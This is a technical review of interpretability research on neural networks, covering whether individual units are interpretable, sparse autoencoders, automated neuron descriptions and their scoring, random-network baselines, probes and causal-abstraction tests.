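By the early 2020s, many researchers had stopped trying to interpret single units because so many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores unrelated concepts in the same units. Researchers therefore turned to auxiliary networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

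In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of that layer's units easy to interpret.

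The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each unit's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, using weaker tools and an older model.

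These percentages depend on what counts as one job. During training, one unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one concept growing new branches, but someone with a fixed list might see three concepts, or none. Cammarata accepts that the figure depends on such choices and on how many of a unit's weak outputs one includes, and says it is only a rough guide.

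Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide a more objective measurement in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In a newer Qwen model, they set the weakest 92.2% of unit outputs to zero at every step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Strong outputs therefore seem to have most of the influence on the model's predictions, nearly the opposite of what Oikarinen and Weng found. The two studies used different models and different measures of influence, so both could be right. Tigges and colleagues concede that some units really are polysemantic.

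In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, studied what a unit contributes rather than what makes it respond. In a language model, a unit of this kind multiplies its output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the model's running total. One unit they studied responds both to John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the unit pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of the inputs that activate it did not mention "John".

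Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against units being hopeless mixtures of concepts, though a unit could still contribute different concepts in different texts. It also suggests that Network Dissection may have measured only half of what matters, because its score depends only on which pictures activate a unit, not on the effects of the unit's output.

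A concept can still be spread over many units. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those units represented something related to the fact. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

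Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that units describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running total but not in the units, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This expectation fits the earlier point that the axes of the running total have no special status.

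*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) presents the most direct objection. It measured how many units each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more units. Even if every unit had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one token. The study didn't test whether 90% of unit halves have one main job, but inneratom-ai plans to do so next.

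### Units that respond to what is missing

Network Dissection assumes that a unit represents a concept by responding when the concept is present. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study units that respond when a concept is absent. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept in a picture if adding the concept would lower the unit's output.

This requires only one positive and one negative weight. The earlier unit with a weight of 2 for boat hull and −1 for water encodes the absence of water, because its output falls as water appears. But its mask would lie on hulls, so its best label would be "boat", which leaves out water.

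Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a picture contained a green pixel. The "no green" output had positive weights for red and blue and a negative weight for green. A standard heatmap and the picture patches with the highest output both highlighted the red and blue pixels, which were equally common in pictures with and without green. The green pixel showed up only when they looked for what made the output lowest, or made a heatmap of the "no green" score for a picture that contained green.

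Hesse and colleagues then looked for the same effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 pictures with the highest outputs and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average output was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen from those that had produced the unit's lowest outputs. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, a different type of network. Some of the drop is expected because they chose the patches for their low outputs. The experiment also doesn't establish that people could name what the patches contain, although in the examples the researchers examined, the contents could often be named. One unit responded to border collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

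Adding "not" to the list doesn't solve the problem. Mu and Andreas's 2020 extension of Network Dissection searches for combinations such as "water and not boat" that overlap best with a unit's mask. But "not boat" means only that the mask avoids boats, which is true of any lamp detector. Hesse and colleagues found that the concepts this method had marked with "not" had almost no suppressing effect in VGG19. When they pasted in those concepts, the average output was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units.

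Overlooking a network's use of a feature's absence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every picture of a benign lesion included a colourful patch. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". When the researchers put patches on malignant lesions instead, the corrected network classified only 17% of them correctly, apparently because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Discouraging that as well raised the figure to 43%.

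### Testing a label on new pictures

A mask can overlap with "boat" because the unit responds to boats or because it responds to something that usually appears with them. To check which, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, give the label to an image generator, run the new pictures through the network, and measure how often the unit responds strongly. For one unit, the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both seemed to fit the pictures that activated it most. Generated pictures of beards activated it 26% of the time, and pictures of curly coats 98%.

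In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, labels from Network Dissection activated their units 45% of the time on average, compared with 86% for labels from Ji and colleagues' method. Some of this difference may come from selection, because their method leaves out units without a clear preference and removes labels that fail the check.

A wrong label can also pass the check. A generator prompted for a lifeboat will probably add water, so a unit that responds to water could pass with the label "lifeboat". A label that is too narrow could pass too, since a unit that responds to all boats will respond to lifeboats. Catching that mistake would also require generating pictures of things the label excludes, such as canoes, and checking whether the unit responds to them.

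### When the list lacks a concept

Bau and colleagues treated a concept missing from their list as a limit on how many units they could label, and a longer list would let them label more. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) argue that a missing concept can also distort the concepts already on the list.

They illustrate this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who goes underground gets closer to both at once, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues call depth a frustrating concept, a term borrowed from physics.

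Three concepts are frustrated if the product of their pairwise signs is negative. A pair's sign is + if the two concepts tend to rise together and − if one tends to fall as the other rises. One of the two distances tends to fall as the other rises, and both shrink as depth increases, so the product is (−)(−)(−) = −. In the full method, the third concept is an unnamed direction that a sparse autoencoder finds in the network's activations. The method also weights directions by how much they affect the answer to the task, because ordinary geometric similarity failed to detect the problem.

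They tested this on concept bottleneck models, which reach their answers through a list of named concepts. The first task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tended to occur together, but a solid wing pattern tended to occur with white upperparts and without the gull-like shape. The second task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment oppose each other but both rise with sentiment intensity. In both tasks, frustration between the first two concepts was lower when the model also had the third. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.0488 in each case, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

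In simulations, frustration also made these models less accurate and distorted the relations between their named concepts, while an unrestricted network did about as well as when the hidden concepts agreed with the named ones. A list can therefore contain only sensible words and still misrepresent how the concepts relate. But Parisini and colleagues knew in advance which concept they had left out. With an unfamiliar network, a high score could indicate that the list is incomplete, but people would still have to work out what the missing concept is and whether they have a word for it.

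## Describing units from the text that activates them

A unit can respond to something that isn't on any list of concepts. Researchers can also find out what a unit responds to by collecting the inputs that produce its highest outputs and describing what they have in common. For a language model, they run a large collection of sentences through the network, sort them by the unit's output, and read the sentences at the top, which are called the unit's top-activating examples.

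In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the unit seemed to detect song titles. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

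The network was the same each time. Someone who used only one of these collections would have had a clear description of the unit and no reason to doubt it.

### Patterns in random directions

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 texts from four collections: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other samples from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. BERT turned each text into a vector of 768 numbers, each the output of one unit. The researchers also measured how far each vector extended along random directions, which combine all 768 numbers.

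Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences and looked for patterns, which had to cover at least three of the sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
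| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Ten random sentences from one source sometimes share a pattern, but not often enough to explain the results for units. Random directions produced patterns as often as units did, even though nobody expects a random direction to represent anything. Finding a pattern is therefore very weak evidence that the network uses a direction. The units also averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

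This result looks like the opposite of the one from the rotation experiment in the previous section, where random mixtures of units matched 80% fewer concepts than the units themselves. Two differences may explain this. Bau and colleagues studied a layer where a function acts on each unit separately, while BERT's vectors come from the model's main channel, where there is less reason to expect single entries to be special. Bau and colleagues also used a fixed list of words, while the people annotating BERT could describe a pattern however they liked, including as "flirtation" or "very long sentences", which makes it easier to find a description that fits.

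### Three causes of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector, so the collections occupy different regions of the space. The sentences furthest along a given direction will therefore differ in kind from one collection to another.

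The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The few sentences at the far end of any direction are often close neighbours, so they tend to share a topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost residents of one country might all be fishermen because they live in the same village, and those of another might all be miners, but "north" wouldn't stand for an occupation in either country.

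To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the two was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference was statistically significant, but both matches were weak. A few unusual sentences also recurred often. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top-activating examples, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences.

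The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. Some of the six annotators reported a pattern in little more than half of their sets, while one reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

Some directions did keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by a unit's output and counted how often common tokens appeared in each group. For 1.9% of unit-token pairs, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four collections. If the collections were independent, chance would produce this in about one pair in 13 million. But reading a unit's top ten sentences is a poor way to find such directions, because every sentence involves several concepts and a direction may also align with several. The researchers recommend testing any description on more than one dataset.

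### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

People can't read the top examples for every unit in a large model, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4. They gave it passages that activated a unit, along with the unit's output on each token, and it wrote a short description. To check the descriptions without people, they used simulation scoring. A language model receives the description and some passages, but not the unit's outputs, and guesses the output for each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real outputs.

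Suppose the description is "boats" and the passage is a single sentence:

| | The | lifeboat | sailed | from | the | harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Guess | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2. Subtracting 2 from every number, multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding up the products gives 56. The squared differences from the average add up to 56 for the real outputs and 80 for the guesses, so the score is

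56 / √(56 × 80) ≈ 0.84

The guesses missed "harbour" completely, but the score is still high because the correlation depends mostly on the largest outputs. In practice, the score pools all the tokens from several passages.

According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, which has the same title, the project described all 307,200 units of this type in a version of GPT-2. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they covered most of a unit's behavior when its output was highest. OpenAI acknowledged that the method describes only the text a unit responds to, not what the unit's output does. For example, a unit that responds to full stops might be making a capital letter more likely or counting sentences.

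Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict the unit's activation on every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scoring model reads a description and a passage and decides whether the passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether these are the tokens that activate the unit.

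Suppose the model marks 80 of 100 activating passages and 10 of 100 non-activating passages as matching the description. It classifies 80% of the first group and 90% of the second correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.85. With a description as broad as "nouns", it might mark every passage as a match. It would then classify all of the first group and none of the second correctly, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

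Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 descriptions with the open model Llama 70b costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the saving over the original method at about 150-fold, which also reflects the switch to open models. The cheaper scores don't seem to be worse. People's ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

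The choice of examples affects the description even within one collection of text. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on top-activating examples were concise and specific but often did not fit passages that activated the unit more weakly. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations covered more passages, but some were too vague to be useful. A test that uses only top-activating examples would not reveal that a description fails on weaker ones.

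### An audit of the highest-scoring descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-4 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the unit is active for every string of text that fits the description and for no others.

Researchers tested whether the descriptions matched the units in both directions. First, they asked another model for 20 words or phrases that fit a unit's description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the unit was active. Then they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the unit and checked whether these fit the description. A unit described as "days of the week" responded to a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not to "Thursday", and it also responded in a sentence about the Declaration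 of Independence.

On average, 64% of the strings that fit a description activated the unit (the precision), and 50% of the strings that activated the unit fit its description (the recall). The usual combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50) = 0.56

Descriptions paired with random units had an F1 of 0.00, so the descriptions did contain information. But the simulation score didn't help identify the more accurate descriptions among these 300, because its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

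Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get an excellent simulation score. The score used ten passages, five where the unit's output was highest and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half the description is wrong, but the error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

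The audit was strict in counting any output above zero as a response. Bills and colleagues had concentrated on high outputs, and a description that fits those could easily miss weaker ones, which would lower its recall. But this doesn't explain the low precision, because more than a third of the strings that should have activated a unit produced no positive output at all.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described units affect what the model does. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a unit carries the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. No single unit they tried did this. A model may spread such information over many units, so they also swapped the values of whole groups at once. In most tasks, groups of units with relevant GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as random groups of the same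 size. Groups of units whose outputs closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the layer did contain the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which units carried it.

Some of the trouble comes from English itself. One description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", does not make clear whether the unit should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a compromise, a small structured language for describing what activates a unit. Its descriptions were as accurate as ordinary English ones but shorter and more consistent, and user studies found that they helped people build accurate mental models. However, people must first learn the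 notation, so the descriptions are more precise but fewer readers understand them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A description may also fail because the unit has no single role. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers disagree about how common such units are (see the previous section). Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for directions that are easier to describe.

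A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to copy activation vectors. For each vector x, its first half, the encoder, computes a long list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. Its second half, the decoder, uses these numbers to rebuild the vector from a fixed set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to make the following total small, on average over many vectors:

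‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy x̂. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets its strength. Each direction, together with its number f, is called a feature. This is different from a feature of the input in the 2017 definition of explanation.

Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. We can write the vector (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both options reproduce the vector exactly, but the penalty is 7λ when we use the first two directions and 5λ when we use the third, so training favours using the third alone. If vectors like (3, 4) and (6, 8) appear whenever a text mentions lifeboats, the third direction may stand for lifeboats, even if each of the two units also responds to many other things.

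Bricken and colleagues applied this method to 512 units in a single-layer model, training autoencoders with up to 131,072 features. They left open whether models are really composed of such features or just conveniently described by them. Others have since used the method on much larger models, where it can produce millions of features, so Paulo and colleagues needed an efficient way to write and score descriptions.

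The autoencoder is trained only to rebuild a network's activation vectors fairly well from a few directions. This objective doesn't measure meaning or the original network's behavior, so an autoencoder might find neat features in a network that has learned nothing.

### Features of networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, revised in January 2026, tested this possibility with the kind of random baseline that Adebayo and colleagues had introduced for heatmaps. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared the trained model with several altered versions:

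- One version had random numbers for all its weights, with the same average and spread as the trained weights in each part of the model.
- Another did too, but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching weights at the output.
- A third had the weights that the model started with before training.
- The control had trained weights but received fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token appeared, so no word had a consistent vector.

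They trained sparse autoencoders on layers of each version, sampled 100 features per autoencoder, and had Llama 70b write and score the descriptions. They mainly reported fuzzing scores, expressed as the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one (0.5 if the scorer guesses).

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. A high average score is therefore not enough to show that the features came from learning.

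In the version with its starting weights, for example, one feature responded to the word "papers" and was correctly described that way. Another responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. A feature in a fully random version responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

A random network can have such features because it still gives the same token the same vector every time. Suppose an input is a weighted sum of two directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂), which keeps the weights z₁ and z₂ but applies them to two new directions. An autoencoder can find these directions as easily as the old ones. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make data sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

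Unlike the failed heatmaps, the description of the "papers" feature is true, since the feature does respond to that word. The score is accurate for the description, but it would be a mistake to infer that training had produced something interesting. Other descriptions are wrong. Llama described the "Stark" feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which is readable but has nothing to do with Starkville.

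### Where trained and random networks differ

Other evidence shows that trained and random networks differ, even in their description scores. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that these scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

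Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. For these models, researchers can list in advance some facts that a good set of features should capture, such as "there is a knight on F3". Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from the trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are rare and tend to correspond to particular words, which needn't be true of concepts in a board game.

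The test itself probably matters too. Whether a knight is on F3 depends on the moves so far, so a feature tied to one token would generally fail to track it. Fuzzing, however, only requires a description that fits the feature, and "the word 'papers'" is about the easiest kind to write and check.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how closely each feature was tied to single tokens by calculating the entropy of its activity across the different tokens in its top examples. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it generally stayed lower and did not rise in the same way. In the largest model, only the trained version had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

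Entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is. The control had the highest entropy because its features responded to a mix of unrelated tokens. Still, entropy and the description score together revealed a difference that the score alone did not. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score can't establish that autoencoders find something of value in trained models, not that they find nothing.

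Paulo and colleagues had already tried a score based on what a feature does. They changed a feature's value while the model was writing and measured how well a description fitted the resulting text. Features from a trained autoencoder scored significantly higher than features from a random one. The score also identified features that the other methods had missed, including one that made the model produce words associated with reputation but had no simple description in terms of the text that activated it.

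### What the scores measure

A high description score means that a language model can use the description to tell passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. Each score comes from one collection of text and one way of choosing examples. Three studies from 2026 examine how much the scores depend on these conditions.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation scores on a small Pythia model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict.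 This resembles the BERT illusion, except that here the score changes instead of the description.

Fuzzing was the least reliable method, and even rewording a description changed its scores considerably. This casts some doubt on the results of Heap and colleagues, who relied mainly on fuzzing. But they compared average scores, which were much steadier than the scores of individual features, and their results from detection, the most stable method, supported the same conclusion.

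Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made parts of the autoencoder random and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point throughout training. The resulting descriptions had an average detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. These features were not fully random, however, because the limit allowed a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the direction itself. In a stricter version, random weights largely determined which passages activated each feature, and only about 30% of the descriptions scored above 0.7.

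Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two tests, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a case against using them.

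The third study, Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), shows that the test items can reveal the answers. It examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software that made the tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the incorrect examples and 1.9 in the correct ones. A rule given the number of marks in the incorrect examples, but not the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the description. A similar rule without that number still reached 0.905 on GPT-2 features, but it had no clear advantage on a small sample from another model.

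The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut. Their answers didn't follow the number of marks, and removing the clue left one scorer's results unchanged. Given Chen's finding, a score of 0.84 on these tests isn't enough to show that a description is good, but the finding doesn't show that published comparisons between autoencoders are wrong.

Chen ran a more direct check by shuffling the descriptions of 49 features, using ordinary stretches of text without the clues. The average simulation score was 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with another feature's description. The descriptions therefore contain information about their own features, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in the outputs unexplained.

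Descriptions may improve if the model that writes them can also run experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system that proposes competing descriptions, writes new prompts to test them, and revises them based on the results. Its descriptions were better than those written in a single attempt. This addresses the weakness that Huang and colleagues found, since a system testing whether a unit detects days of the week can try "Thursday". But it could also produce an excellent description of the "papers" feature in an untrained network, so a random baseline would still be necessary to show that a feature came from training.

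## Matching a network's states to the steps of an algorithm

An algorithm can describe both what makes a unit respond and how the network uses the unit's output, whereas a description like "days of the week" covers only the first. The domain people understand is here an algorithm with named intermediate results, and an interpretation pairs each result with part of the network's activations. Researchers can test the pairing by changing those activations and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction.

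### Swapping a state between two inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a toy task with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and answers "yes" if the two checks agree:

B₁ = (a₁ equals a₂)

B₂ = (a₃ equals a₄)

answer = (B₁ equals B₂)

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, B₁ is true and B₂ is false, so the answer is "no".

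A small network, simplified from theirs, can do the same task. Its first layer has four units, which compute max(0, a₁ − a₂), max(0, a₂ − a₁), max(0, a₃ − a₄) and max(0, a₄ − a₃). The later layers add the first two outputs, add the last two, and output "yes" if the sums are equal. The proposed interpretation pairs B₁ with the first two units and counts B₁ as true when both output zero.

To test this, we can use an interchange intervention, which takes a state the network computes for one input and inserts it while the network processes another. The base input 1, 1, 0, 1 gives first-layer outputs of (0, 0, 0, 1), and the source input 0, 1, 1, 1 gives (0, 1, 0, 0). We run the network on the base but replace the first two outputs with those from the source, which makes the layer (0, 1, 0, 1). Both sums are now 1, so the network's answer changes from "no" to "yes". The algorithm predicts the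 same change, because B₁ from the source and B₂ from the base are both false.

If we had paired B₁ with the first unit alone, the swap would have replaced a zero with a zero, and the network would still have answered "no" where the algorithm predicts "yes". An interpretation can therefore fail this test even if the network gets every ordinary input right. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how closely an algorithm fits a network by the share of swaps that give the predicted result, called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

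In a real network, B₁ may lie along a direction that involves many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced a search for a map φ that rewrites a layer's activation vector in new coordinates. The researcher applies φ to the base and source vectors, swaps some of the new coordinates, and converts the result back with the inverse of φ. Training adjusts φ, but not the network, so that the swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible. In the original method, φ can only rotate the axes. If φ can be more complicated, a good match may come from what φ has learned rather than from the network.

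### Control tasks for probes

Researchers had already met this problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activation vectors. A probe's high accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the network represents the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

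"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" proposed training the same probe on a control task with meaningless answers. For parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

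These were the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one could memorise nearly any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to recognise.

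A probe only reads a network's activations, while an interchange intervention changes them and measures the effect on the network's behavior. This might seem to solve the problem, since the right answer has to come from the network rather than from the map.

### A map that fits almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't. If φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five assumptions:

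- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activation vector in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
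- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The toy network above breaks the second assumption, because 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both produce four zeros. Suppose instead that a layer has two units and gives each of the 16 inputs its own vector. If we read the inputs as binary numbers, 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13 and 0, 1, 1, 1 is 7, and we can let φ send their vectors to (13, 13) and (7, 7). Swapping the first coordinate from input 7 into input 13 gives (7, 13). φ sends no ordinary input's vector to these coordinates, so we can assign them to any unused activation vector. The algorithm predicts "yes" for this swap, so we choose one that makes the network answer "yes".

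We can do the same for every other swap. The proof shows that we never run out of vectors, because each answer has a continuous region of vectors that produce it, while the swaps can be listed one by one. The resulting map passes every test, but it is only a lookup table that contains the algorithm's steps. All the network provides is the ability to produce each answer.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable. They prove, for instance, that language models of the usual design almost certainly satisfy the second before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in some models. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. They therefore trained flexible maps to test whether one can be found in practice.

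Their main language task uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and break off after "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm computes one intermediate result, whether the giver was named first or second, and then answers with the other person. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps could match the algorithm to every model. Before training, when the weights were random, swap accuracy was 100% at every size. These untrained networks can't do the task, so they break the fifth assumption too, and the match doesn't describe how they do it.

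Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew, because they had trained it in. There are two ways to compute the same logical formula:

(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

The first algorithm has "A and B" and "B and C" as intermediate results, and the second has "B" and "A or C". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first pair in their second layer and others to hold the second pair. In that layer, rotations matched each network perfectly to its own algorithm but reached only about 75% or 65% accuracy with the other one. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared. This result is more troubling than the one for random networks because these networks solve the task, and a researcher who tried only the wrong algorithm with a flexible map would have seen nearly perfect accuracy.

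The flexible maps didn't always succeed. In a version of the toy task, one proposed algorithm copied the first input and did everything else in one step. Swap accuracy stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A map trained on only 1,000 examples could fit them with over 99% accuracy, but with 1,280,000 examples it couldn't exceed 55% even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for the complicated function that the proof requires.

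### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

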